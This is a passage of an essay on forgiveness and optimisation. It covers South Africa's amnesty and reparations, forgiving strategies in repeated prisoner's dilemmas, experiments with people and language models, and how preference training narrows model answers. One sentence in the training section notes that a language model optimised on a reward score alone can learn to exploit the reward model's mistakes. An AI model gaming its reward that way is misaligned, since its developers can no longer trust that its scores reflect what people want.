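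The other reading is that justice for Nontsikelelo Biko and peace for the country are different kinds of good, so gaining one does not make up for losing the other. The negotiators may have chosen correctly and still left a moral remainder, her unmet claim to justice. The judgment gives this reading some support. Mahomed called the choice an "agonising" balancing act and acknowledged that the victims might be making a greater sacrifice than the perpetrators. He also quoted Kant's remark, from Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, that nothing straight was ever made from the crooked timber of humanity.

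But the court was deciding only whether Parliament had the power to pass the law, and Mahomed said that its wisdom was not the court's concern. The difficulty of the choice is not good evidence that the values have no common measure either. Nobody could say how many recovered bodies would make up for one abandoned murder trial, but nobody could calculate the risk of civil war, and the two difficulties feel much the same to the people choosing. The claim that the families were still owed something is easier to defend because, like the claim of Ines's friend, who lost his wedding speech because of her brother's last evening, it does not depend on Berlin being right.

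The amnesty given to Griffiths Mxenge's killers challenges the utilitarian reading. Dirk Coetzee, the policeman who had commanded the death squad, told a newspaper about the murder in 1989, so the family already knew who was responsible. In May 1997 a court convicted him and two of his men. Less than three months later, before the court had sentenced them, the committee gave all three amnesty. Mahomed's first reason for giving up prosecutions was a lack of evidence, but there had been enough evidence to convict these men.

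A utilitarian would answer that the rule had to be general. If the state had imprisoned Coetzee, who was among the first to expose the death squads, while freeing colleagues who had kept quiet until 1996, other people with secrets would have learned to say nothing. That is a good reason for the rule, but it concerns other crimes and other families, and it does not show that Churchill Mxenge received anything in return for what he lost.

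### What only the victims could give

The law treated Coetzee the same way as the killers of Amy Biehl, an American student whom a crowd murdered near Cape Town in 1993. Her parents did not oppose amnesty for the four men convicted of killing her. They shook hands with the men's families and later gave two of the men jobs at a foundation named after her. The Mxenge family, by contrast, had fought amnesty as far as the Constitutional Court. The committee did not have to consider either family's attitude to amnesty.

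A perpetrator could also be forgiven without being freed. Eugene de Kock, who later commanded the same police unit as Coetzee, received amnesty for some crimes. The Mail & Guardian's *Eugene ‘Prime Evil’ de Kock testifies at Khampepe Commission* (2026) reports that the committee refused it for some of his worst, finding that he had gone beyond his orders. In 1997 he asked to apologise in private to the widows of policemen killed by a bomb he had helped arrange. Pumla Gobodo-Madikizela, a psychologist who worked for the Commission, writes in *A Human Being Died That Night* (2003) that one of them wept for him as well as for her husband and wanted to hold his hand. He stayed in prison for other murders until 2015.

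In "On Forgiveness" (2001), the philosopher Jacques Derrida retells the testimony of a woman whose husband had been tortured and killed by police. She said that only she could forgive, not a government or commission, and that she wasn't ready to. The amnesty was consistent with her statement because the law did not define amnesty as forgiveness.

The hearings were less careful. Tutu presided in his archbishop's robes, praised people who forgave, and told the country that it had no future without forgiveness. Commissioners sometimes asked grieving relatives whether they were ready to forgive. The anthropologist Richard Wilson, who studied the process in Johannesburg's townships, argues in *The Politics of Truth and Reconciliation in South Africa* (2001) that the process left little room for the many people who wanted punishment. A widow who said on national television that she hated her husband's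 killer could seem to be holding the country back.

Tutu replied that forgiveness mainly frees the person who forgives, and that nobody had to do it. Many witnesses also forgave willingly, often for their own religious reasons. But a victim can hardly forgive freely when her refusal would disappoint an archbishop and a television audience. A utilitarian planner would be tempted to use this pressure, because public forgiveness calms people even when it is insincere.

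Amnesty also made things harder for victims who would not or could not forgive. They had been able to hope that punishment would bring the matter to an end, as Arendt thought it could, but they lost that hope once the killer had amnesty.

### Did it reconcile people?

The best-known evidence comes from the political scientist James Gibson, who reported it in *Overcoming Apartheid* (2004). In 2000 and 2001 his team interviewed 3,727 people face to face: 2,004 black, 991 white, 487 Coloured (the South African term for people of mixed ancestry) and 245 of Asian origin. He measured reconciliation in four parts:

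- trust and respect between races
- willingness to tolerate political opponents
- support for human rights and the rule of law
- acceptance of the country's new institutions

About a third of black respondents were at least somewhat reconciled by this measure, compared with more than half of white and Coloured respondents and about half of those of Asian origin. Five years after the hearings began, the group that apartheid had harmed most was the least reconciled.

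Gibson also asked whether people accepted the Commission's findings, such as that apartheid was a crime against humanity. Those who did tended to be more reconciled. The connection was clear among white respondents but much weaker among black respondents, who had less to learn about apartheid from a commission. The survey cannot show that the Commission made people more reconciled, because Gibson had no comparable interviews from before the hearings, and people who already got on with other races may have found its conclusions easier to accept.

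An experiment within the survey gives better evidence about amnesty itself. Interviewers told each person a story about a man who receives amnesty for a political killing, and varied the details at random. People thought the amnesty fairer if the victim's family had been able to speak in public, if the man had apologised, and above all if the family received compensation. The real amnesty did not require an apology, and compensation was the part the government was slowest to provide.

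Studies of the victims are less encouraging. Debra Kaminer and colleagues (2001) assessed 134 survivors of abuse, some of whom had testified in public, some in private and some not at all. The three groups had similar rates of depression and post-traumatic stress, and were similarly willing to forgive. Less forgiving survivors had more psychiatric problems, but it is hard to tell which caused the other. David Backer interviewed victims around Cape Town in 2002–03 and many of the same people again in 2008, when far fewer approved of the amnesty.

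The only large randomised trial of this kind of process took place in Sierra Leone. Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi (2016) studied ceremonies at which victims of the civil war described what had happened to them and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. They compared 200 villages, some chosen at random to hold the ceremonies and the rest made to wait. In the villages with ceremonies, people forgave more, had more friends and gave more to community projects. They also had more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and the effects lasted for nearly three years. The ceremonies differed from South Africa's hearings and offered no amnesty, but the result is close to what the families in the AZAPO case feared, because the community gained while some of the people who had already suffered most were harmed.

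### What the state still owed

Victims were supposed to receive reparations as part of the bargain. The Commission recognised about 22,000 victims and proposed paying each roughly 17,000 to 23,000 rand a year for six years. In 2003 the government instead made a single payment to each of 30,000 rand, about $4,000, which was less than a third of the lowest total proposed. The reparations fund still held more than a billion rand two decades later, so a lack of money was not the only obstacle.

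The two readings judge this failure differently. A utilitarian can criticise it as a waste, since 30,000 rand more would have helped a poor widow a great deal and done little harm to the national budget. But on this view she would have no complaint if the money had gone to a school that did more good, which is close to Mahomed's argument about the state's resources. On Didcott's view she would still have one, because the state took a legal claim from her in particular and a school for other people's children does not repay her. Even Mahomed expected victims to receive some reparation of their own, so the government fell short on either judge's reasoning.

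The bargain also depended on prosecuting people who had refused to take part or whom the committee had turned down. A former policeman who thought prison would be ten times as bad as confessing in public would have reason to apply for amnesty only if he put his chance of going to prison above 10%. Fear of prosecution led many security policemen to apply, but few senior army officers did so after a court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, of murder in October 1996. If the state then prosecuted nobody, those who had kept silent would have been better off than those who confessed.

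The Truth and Reconciliation Commission passed about 300 cases to prosecutors, but very few reached court. In 2002 the president pardoned 33 prisoners, mostly from the former liberation movements. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch objected that the Commission's amnesty committee had refused amnesty to at least some of them. In 2005 the government adopted guidelines that let prosecutors drop cases on grounds similar to those for amnesty, but a court struck them down in 2008. Adriaan Vlok, a former police minister, pleaded guilty in 2007 to the attempted murder of the clergyman Frank Chikane and received a suspended sentence.

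João Rodrigues was the last policeman to see the activist Ahmed Timol before Timol fell from the tenth floor of police headquarters in Johannesburg in 1971. A second inquest found in 2017 that police had murdered Timol, and prosecutors charged Rodrigues, but he died in 2021 without a trial. Judges in his case called for an investigation into whether politicians had blocked such prosecutions, as Daily Maverick's *Restless ghosts* (2026) recounts.

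In January 2025 the families of 25 victims went to court to demand an inquiry, and in May President Cyril Ramaphosa announced one under Sisi Khampepe, a retired Constitutional Court judge. She had served on the amnesty committee and later as a senior prosecutor, and the former presidents Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma argued that this could make her biased. *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe* (Thamm, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Constitutional Court dismissed their attempt to remove her.

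The witnesses have contradicted one another. Silas Ramaite, a former senior prosecutor, testified that the justice minister Brigitte Mabandla told him to halt the investigations, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*. He also said that the national police chief had accused prosecutors of trying to target ANC leaders. Mabandla denies giving the instruction and says she was in the Central African Republic on the day of the alleged call, though she has no records to confirm this, according to UA.News' *Mabandla denies ordering halt to TRC prosecutions* (2026). Mbeki told the inquiry in October 2026 that claims of a secret deal with apartheid's generals were a "complete fabrication", and blamed the prosecutors for the delays. Timol's nephew, who had long alleged political interference, withdrew that allegation and accused the prosecutors of "deliberate ineptitude".

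If there was a secret deal, its makers could have defended it with the same argument as the original amnesty, that trials of generals or ANC leaders might endanger the peace. A utilitarian would have to take that seriously, although the danger was much smaller by 2004 than in 1993. But the original amnesty required a full confession, gave victims a hearing and was based on a published constitution, while a secret deal would have let killers go free without telling the families anything.

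The inquiry has not yet reported. In November 2026 Ramaphosa extended it for the third time, giving it until 31 May 2027 to deliver its findings, because many witnesses had yet to testify, according to SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026). Prosecutors still had about 130 cases open in April 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *Dangers of digging for truth* (2026). The head of the unit responsible for those cases told the inquiry that suspects had formed a WhatsApp group to warn one another when investigators were coming, and that one man had set his dogs on the investigators.

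## Repeated games in which forgiving pays

South Africa's victims gave up their legal claims largely for other people's benefit. In a continuing relationship, the person who overlooks a wrong may benefit from doing so herself. Mathematicians, biologists and economists have worked out when this happens, and their results are the best evidence that someone who only wants a high score can have a reason to forgive.

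Most of this work uses a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two farmers, Ruth and Carl, can each help with the other's harvest. If both help, each scores 3. If only one helps, the helper scores 0 and the other scores 5. If neither helps, each scores 1. Whatever Carl does, Ruth scores more by staying at home (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for Carl. Yet both score less if they both stay at home than if they both help. Game theorists call helping "cooperating" and staying at home "defecting".

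Repeating the game every year changes this, because Ruth can make her help next year depend on what Carl does now. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated game against each other. Tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A tit-for-tat player punishes every defection but cooperates again after the other player cooperates once.

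### How one mistake starts a feud

Tit-for-tat works badly when people make mistakes. Suppose Ruth and Carl both play it, and one year Ruth means to help but her tractor breaks down. Carl knows only that she didn't come, so the next year he stays at home. Ruth helps him that year because he helped her the year before. The year after that, Ruth stays at home and Carl helps, since each is copying what the other did last. They keep taking turns letting each other down, and each averages 2.5 points a year instead of 3.

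Only another mistake can end this alternation. If the farmer whose turn it is to stay at home helps by mistake, both go back to helping every year. If the farmer whose turn it is to help stays at home by mistake, both stay at home every year until a later mistake starts the alternation again.

If all these mistakes are equally likely, Ruth and Carl will in the long run spend a quarter of their time helping each other, half of it taking turns and a quarter of it both staying at home. Their average is (3 × ¼) + (2.5 × ½) + (1 × ¼) = 2.25 points, the same as if each tossed a coin every year to decide whether to help. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this average, because the feuds then last longer too. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat deteriorates like this however low the error rate is. But the decline can take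 a very long time to begin. If each farmer makes one mistake in a thousand years, their first feud will start after about 500 years on average.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. A player of generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, and after a defection she cooperates with a fixed probability, *q*. A higher *q* ends feuds sooner but makes her easier to exploit. The table gives her partner's average yearly score, assuming neither player makes mistakes.

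| Share of defections she forgives (*q*) | Partner always helps | Partner helps every other year | Partner never helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.67 |

If she forgives a skipped year at most one third of the time, her partner can't do better than to help every year. Above one third, he gains by skipping every other year, and above one half, he also does better by never helping than by always helping.

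The general formula uses four letters: *T* for the score from defecting against a cooperator (5), *R* for cooperating together (3), *P* for defecting together (1) and *S* for cooperating alone (0). The highest safe *q* is the smaller of these two numbers:

- 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), which is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A partner who skips one year gains *T* − *R* = 2 points. The next year he loses *R* − *S* = 3 points unless she forgives him, so he breaks even when 3(1 − *q*) = 2.
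- (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*), which is 2/4 = 1/2. A partner who never helps averages 1 + 4*q*, which reaches 3 when *q* is one half.

If Ruth and Carl both forgive one defection in three, a feud lasts three years on average, counting the year of the mistake. In each of those years they score 5 points between them instead of 6, so the pair loses about three points per mistake. With one mistake in every hundred moves, each averages about 2.97 points a year, compared with 2.25 under strict tit-for-tat.

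The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund reached the same figure of one third in 1992 by simulating evolution. They started with 100 randomly chosen strategies, all subject to error, and let the successful ones spread. Defectors usually took over unless the starting group included something close to tit-for-tat. When it did, the tit-for-tat players nearly died out, recovered once the defectors had run out of players to exploit, and then lost ground to more forgiving players. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes their conclusion that tit-for-tat is "the pivot, rather than the aim" of the process.

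Grim repeated the simulation and found that the winning strategy, which forgave three defections in ten, had at one point shrunk to less than a trillionth of its original share. In any real population, it would have died out long before it could win. When Grim instead placed the players on a grid, where each played only its neighbours and copied the most successful of them, the best strategy forgave two defections in three. According to the table, a partner who never helps could exploit such a player badly, but on a grid, generous players can form clusters in which they mostly meet each other.

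High scores in these games depend on ending feuds, which players can also do without forgiving. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, describe a player who repeats her last move if it scored well and changes it if it scored badly. Suppose Ruth and Carl both play this way, and Ruth misses a year by mistake. She scores 5, so she stays at home again. Carl scores 0, so he stays at home too. Both then score badly and go back to helping. But if Carl always helped, Ruth would keep taking advantage of him until her next mistake.

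### When forgiving stops paying

The safe rate of forgiveness depends on the payoffs and on how long the relationship is likely to last. If defecting against a cooperator scored 6 instead of 5, the safe rate would be zero, because a partner could skip every other year without losing anything. If there is a one in eight chance each year that the partnership will end, next year's punishment matters less and the safe rate falls from 33% to about 24%. If that chance is one in three or higher, the safe rate is zero. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

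Forgiving also lowers a player's score when the partner won't change. Against someone who never helps, a strict player scores 1 in each year after the first, while one who forgives a third of the time averages 0.67.

Forgiveness loses its advantage if nobody makes mistakes. Grim points out that error-free tit-for-tat players never fall into a feud, so a more generous player among them scores the same as they do and can't spread. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that an optimised future would be forgiving. A society with good enough records could tell Ruth's broken tractor from a deliberate snub, so it could excuse every accident and would have no reason in these games to overlook a deliberate wrong. It would still have a reason to stop punishing a partner who had started to cooperate again, because that part of tit-for-tat works even without errors.

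### An experiment with people

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested whether people do better by forgiving. They paired 384 volunteers anonymously in a laboratory at Harvard. In each round, a player could give up 2 points so that her partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the version of the game. After every round there was a seven in eight chance of another. In the main versions, the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Players found out when it had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's, so when a partner gave nothing, it might have been an accident.

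The researchers measured leniency and forgiveness separately. A player was lenient if she kept cooperating after her partner's first defection, and forgiving if she returned to cooperation after she had started to punish. When the gift was worth 8 points and the computer reversed no choices, players were lenient on 42% of the possible occasions and forgiving on 19%. Those figures rose to 77% and 47% when the computer reversed one choice in 16, and were 66% and 32% when it reversed one in eight.

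Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated how many people used each of 20 strategies in their last few games, and calculated what each strategy would earn against that mix of players. The table shows six of the strategies, for the smallest and largest gifts, in games where one choice in eight was reversed.

| Strategy | Share of players, gift of 3 | Points per game | Share of players, gift of 8 | Points per game |
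|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 3.7 | 23% | 21.0 |
| Never cooperate again after one defection | 14% | 3.0 | 4% | 24.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.4 | 7% | 29.0 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 5% | 1.5 | 20% | 29.7 |
| Give up for good after three bad rounds in a row | 6% | 1.8 | 11% | 29.2 |
| Always cooperate | 0% | −1.3 | 6% | 28.1 |

With the small gift, always defecting earned the most and always cooperating lost points. With the large gift, people who overlooked every defection earned more than people who stopped cooperating for good after the first one. Nearly a quarter of players still always defected, although this earned the least. Many of them rarely tried cooperating, so they had little chance to discover that it earned more.

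The study's title slightly overstates the benefit of forgiveness. With the large gift, players who gave up for good after three bad rounds earned within 2% of the best strategy in use. With a gift worth 4 points, the best strategy in use was to give up for good after only two bad rounds. Being slow to anger clearly helped, but being willing to take back someone who had repeatedly let you down, which is what the no-release claim is about, made much less difference.

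Many players wrote afterwards that they had ignored a first defection because they assumed it was an error, which is closer to excusing than to forgiving. In a separate task, Fudenberg and colleagues measured how much money each player would give to a stranger. Generous players were no more lenient than others, so the researchers concluded that leniency was mainly a way to earn more.

The main result held up in one replication, from 2016, which FORRT's register of repeated studies records as successful on its page *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. In an earlier experiment, described in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar also reported that accidental errors reduced cooperation when a person's partner played strict tit-for-tat.

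### Language models as players

Researchers have also tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in these games. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, paired GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with a simple program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. Rewording the instructions made little difference. Even when the researchers explained that the other player would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round. It began to cooperate again only when they told it that players sometimes make mistakes, information that also makes people more forgiving.

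GPT-4 lost no points by refusing to forgive in this test. In Akata and colleagues' version, defecting against a cooperator scored 10 and mutual cooperation scored 8, so over the last nine rounds GPT-4 could earn 90 points by defecting and only 72 by cooperating. GPT-4 had also been told how many rounds there would be, so defecting was the right choice for a player who wanted only points.

Other models of that period were more lenient. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving towards opponents who seldom defected.

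Newer models also differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that this depends on their developer and generation, although they play competitive games in similarly rational ways. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers asked four models to write complete strategies in words, turned these into programs, and let the programs compete in a simulated population. They found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

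The most detailed recent test concerns apologies. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, described the result of one round to two copies of the same model, asked each whether it wanted to apologise, showed each the other's answer, and asked both for their next move. When one copy had defected against a cooperator and then apologised, the wronged copy cooperated in the next round at these rates:

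- Claude Opus 4.8: about 76%
- GPT-5.5: about 66%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: about 46%
- Mistral Large 3: about 21%

When the offending copy of Claude didn't apologise, the wronged copy cooperated only 46% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after such a defection, so the same comparison wasn't possible for them.

In a second experiment, a model that apologised could also take on some of the other's penalty points. GPT-5.5 offered to do so in 29 of 30 cases after defecting against a cooperator, and both copies cooperated every time. Mistral made the offer in all 30 cases, but the wronged copy cooperated in only one. With Claude, both copies cooperated less often after an apology with compensation (3 of 14 cases) than after one without (9 of 16). Compensation had no consistent effect across the models. Because the models chose whether to offer it, the comparison can't show what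 caused the difference.

These percentages are hard to compare with the safe rate of one third because the payoffs were different. By the same formula, a player could safely forgive two thirds of defections in one of Ufeoshi and colleagues' three versions of the game, three quarters in another and none in the harshest, but the percentages pool all three. The models also made one choice based on a described history instead of playing many rounds, so the test could not show whether forgiving left them better off.

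### Forgiveness as a useful practice

Utilitarians had a theory of blame that fits these results years before anyone simulated them. In "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that the point of blaming people is to change what they do. A teacher has reason to blame a boy who skipped his homework out of laziness, because blame may make him work, but no reason to blame a boy who couldn't understand it. A utilitarian can likewise say that Carl should give up his anger once it has stopped making Ruth more reliable and only prolongs the feud.

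Hare's distinction between everyday principles and critical reasoning explains why Carl shouldn't work this out again each time. Overlooking a defection always loses a point or two that year and can bring a gain only through its effect on later years. Someone who is angry and tired will see the loss more clearly than the gain. It is therefore better for people to grow up ready to forgive, to a degree set by critical reasoning. The formula for *q* gives that degree for one very simple world. In that world, a planner with a single objective would want Ruth and Carl to be forgiving people who don't think about their scores when they forgive.

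Critics will answer that a rule which lets one defection in three go unpunished has nothing to do with forgiveness. Forgiving someone means giving up resentment while still judging that they did wrong, and a program that follows the rule neither resents nor judges. It treats a defection caused by a broken tractor the same as a betrayal, and an apology makes no difference to it. Arendt thought that nobody could predict forgiveness, and nobody can predict how the program will respond to a particular defection either, but only because its response is random. Tom would not feel forgiven if Maria told him she was letting him off because of a die roll.

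P. F. Strawson made a deeper version of this complaint in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). He thought people who justify blame only by its effects treat each other as things to manage or train. When Maria resents Tom's lie, she is responding to the ill will it expressed, and she forgives him if she comes to see him differently. Forgiving has good effects, but they are not her reason for doing it. A utilitarian can accept this description of Maria and still say that the effects are why it is good for people to be like her. The two views differ about cases where forgiving would do no good, such as forgiving a dead man whom nobody else remembers. On Strawson's view, Maria could still have a reason to forgive him, but a utilitarian would have to find some benefit, perhaps to Maria herself.

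A defender of optimisation can also reply that institutions may need only the rule, since an institution such as a credit bureau has no resentment to overcome. Laws that make old records expire apply even to people who were never sorry, and South Africa's amnesty committee didn't require remorse. Such a rule can give Tom a second chance and still leave Maria free to decide whether to forgive him.

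The games support that reply less well than they seem to, because Ruth benefits from her own leniency. She deals with Carl every year, so when she ends a feud, she gets half of what the pair gains. An employer who hires a man with a recent conviction bears the risk alone, and if the man does well, he may take his good reference to another firm. Each employer can therefore do better by being strict, even if all of them would be better off if everyone were lenient. Employers who don't expect a long relationship with the people they judge will need a law or outside funding to make them as forgiving as Ruth.

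## AI systems that optimise one measure: uniform answers and repeated rejections

Many employers now use software to make the first decision about applicants, and several may buy it from the same company. If one of these employers rejects an applicant, the others may too, which is relevant to the no-release claim. Language models are relevant to the dissent claim because developers train them to give the answers that score highest on a single measure of what people like.

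### How votes become a score

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. The usual next step, described in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), is to train it on people's preferences. The model writes two answers to the same request, such as suggesting a drink, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. They include the penalty because a language model trained on the score alone can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

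Suppose 60% of people prefer the answer "coffee" and 40% prefer "tea". In the reward model, the odds of someone choosing coffee are *e* raised to the power of coffee's score minus tea's score. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so coffee's score is higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

How often the trained model suggests coffee depends on this gap, the starting model and the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives a formula in which training multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(score ÷ penalty weight), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A weight of 1 multiplies the odds of coffee by 1.5, and a weight of 0.1 multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58.

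| Penalty weight | Coffee, if the starting model suggested it 50% of the time | Coffee, if the starting model suggested it 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 100% |

The votes are the same in every row, but tea almost disappears when a developer lowers the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.1. Xiao and colleagues point out that with no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to determine every answer, much as the planner who only added up value gave every unit to cities.

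The last column shows a different problem. If the starting model mostly suggested tea, a weight of 1 leaves it suggesting tea 73% of the time, even though most people prefer coffee. Xiao and colleagues therefore blame the penalty itself for passing on the starting model's bias. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences virtually vanish, "preference collapse", and show that it can happen even if the reward model matches people's preferences perfectly.

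*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a penalty of this kind never removes an answer completely. But with an even start and a weight of 0.1, tea appears only 1.7% of the time, so someone who asked 50 times would see it less than once on average. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the protection is weak because the penalty is large when a model gives answers that the starting model would rarely have given, but small when it stops giving answers that the starting model often gave. Dropping tea altogether from an even start adds a penalty of only 0.69 times the weight. If developers measured the difference in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, the penalty would be infinite.

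*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the goal of getting the highest average score. The penalty counteracts that goal but doesn't remove it. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each answer by how often the model already gives it, so that common answers get smaller rewards. In the planning tasks studied in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a strong penalty preserved variety but lowered accuracy in training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a penalty weight of 0.02 on eight very small models. On average, 99.6% of the outputs were valid, but variety collapsed in all eight models.

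### What the score leaves out

A 60–40 split could mean that everybody is nearly indifferent and picks coffee slightly more often, or that 60% of people always want coffee and 40% can't stand it. The reward model produces the same gap of 0.41 in both cases, because it treats all choices as coming from one underlying scale with some randomness added. A firm preference for tea therefore counts the same as a coffee drinker's passing whim. Critics mean something close to this when they complain that an optimiser treats dissent as error.

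Someone also has to decide whose choices to collect and how to combine them. Laufer and colleagues stress that these are value judgements. They add that people sometimes choose a measure simply because it is easy to compute with.

Reproducing the split is not always the best policy, though. If a model suggests coffee every time, it suits 60% of people. If it suggests coffee at random 60% of the time and tea otherwise, it suits only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because it often offers tea to coffee drinkers and coffee to tea drinkers. A utilitarian choosing between these policies would pick the uniform one. It would be better still for the model to ask people what they like, which could suit everyone.

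Asking people what they prefer helps less when the question is whether it is wrong to eat meat. Someone who hasn't decided has no preference to report, and may want to know that thoughtful people disagree. If a model gives millions of undecided people the same answer, it could also help create the agreement it appears to reflect. Mill's worry about opinions that nobody has to defend would then apply.

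Developers who want to reproduce the split can use a method from Xiao and colleagues, which replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. In theory, the trained model then matches the 60–40 preference exactly, whatever the starting model did. When Xiao and colleagues tried a version of the method on two small models, the mismatch between the models' answers and the reward model's preferences shrank by 29% and 41%, so most of it remained.

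### How similar the answers are

The best-known evidence of uniformity comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, chose 100 of them, and gave each one 50 times to each of more than 70 language models. They compared answers using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists match, with 1 as a perfect match. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

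Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of some iPhone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models gave identical mottos for a page about success, but this is less surprising because both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

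Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each of several hundred answers. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Training can magnify such errors. If people are evenly divided between two answers but the reward model wrongly scores one 0.2 higher, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 would make a model that initially gave both equally often choose the higher-scored answer 88% of the time.

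*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the study on 15 models. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, while the OpenAI models were older versions of GPT-4. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, so the effect persisted in a newer generation of models.

But Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that the number measures how similar the ideas are, because two answers to one request share a topic, a length and a tone even when their ideas differ. A metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief can easily score 0.7. In the original data, between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in general scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but less than the first comparison suggested.

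A count of the ideas themselves is easier to interpret. Jiang and colleagues reported two main clusters of metaphors for time, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, 80.5% of the new answers mentioned a river, as did 90.2% of those they rechecked from the original study. The rest used dozens of other images, and weavers were a small minority. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

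Nobody knows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most would do so if asked for a metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to write metaphors, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The cause is uncertain too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share training data or train on each other's outputs, but leave the question open. Preference training probably contributes, since Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that it made a model's outputs less varied than ordinary fine-tuning did. The models' narrow range of metaphors is weak evidence about how they treat dissent. Xiao and colleagues cite a more relevant study. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and others compared language models with opinion polls and found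 that models often gave the most common opinion a probability above 99%.

Users can recover some of the variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, though the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Users may therefore still be able to get a rare answer that training has made less likely, but only if they suspect it exists.

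### Three kinds of pluralism for a model

Researchers who want models to serve people with different values call their goal pluralistic alignment. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed three versions of it. If somebody asks whether doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives, they would lead to different replies:

- An Overton pluralist model sets out every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that are publicly acceptable at a given time.
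- A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies, such as that of a Catholic bishop or a Dutch doctor.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so that if 70% of Canadians say yes, it says yes in 70% of conversations.

Each version still requires someone to make a decision. For an Overton model, someone must judge which views are reasonable, and a model limited to views considered respectable in 1700 might have left out the abolition of slavery. A steerable model can tell people only what they already think. A distributional model reproduces the population's prejudices as well as its convictions, and each user still sees only one answer.

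Developers have since built systems of all three kinds. In Modular Pluralism, from 2024, a main model consults several smaller ones, each trained on a particular community's writing, and another model summarises the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several viewpoints by itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes reward models fitted to individual users or groups, which can steer a model with little information about those people. It also lists two widely used tests that compare a model's answers with national and international opinion surveys.

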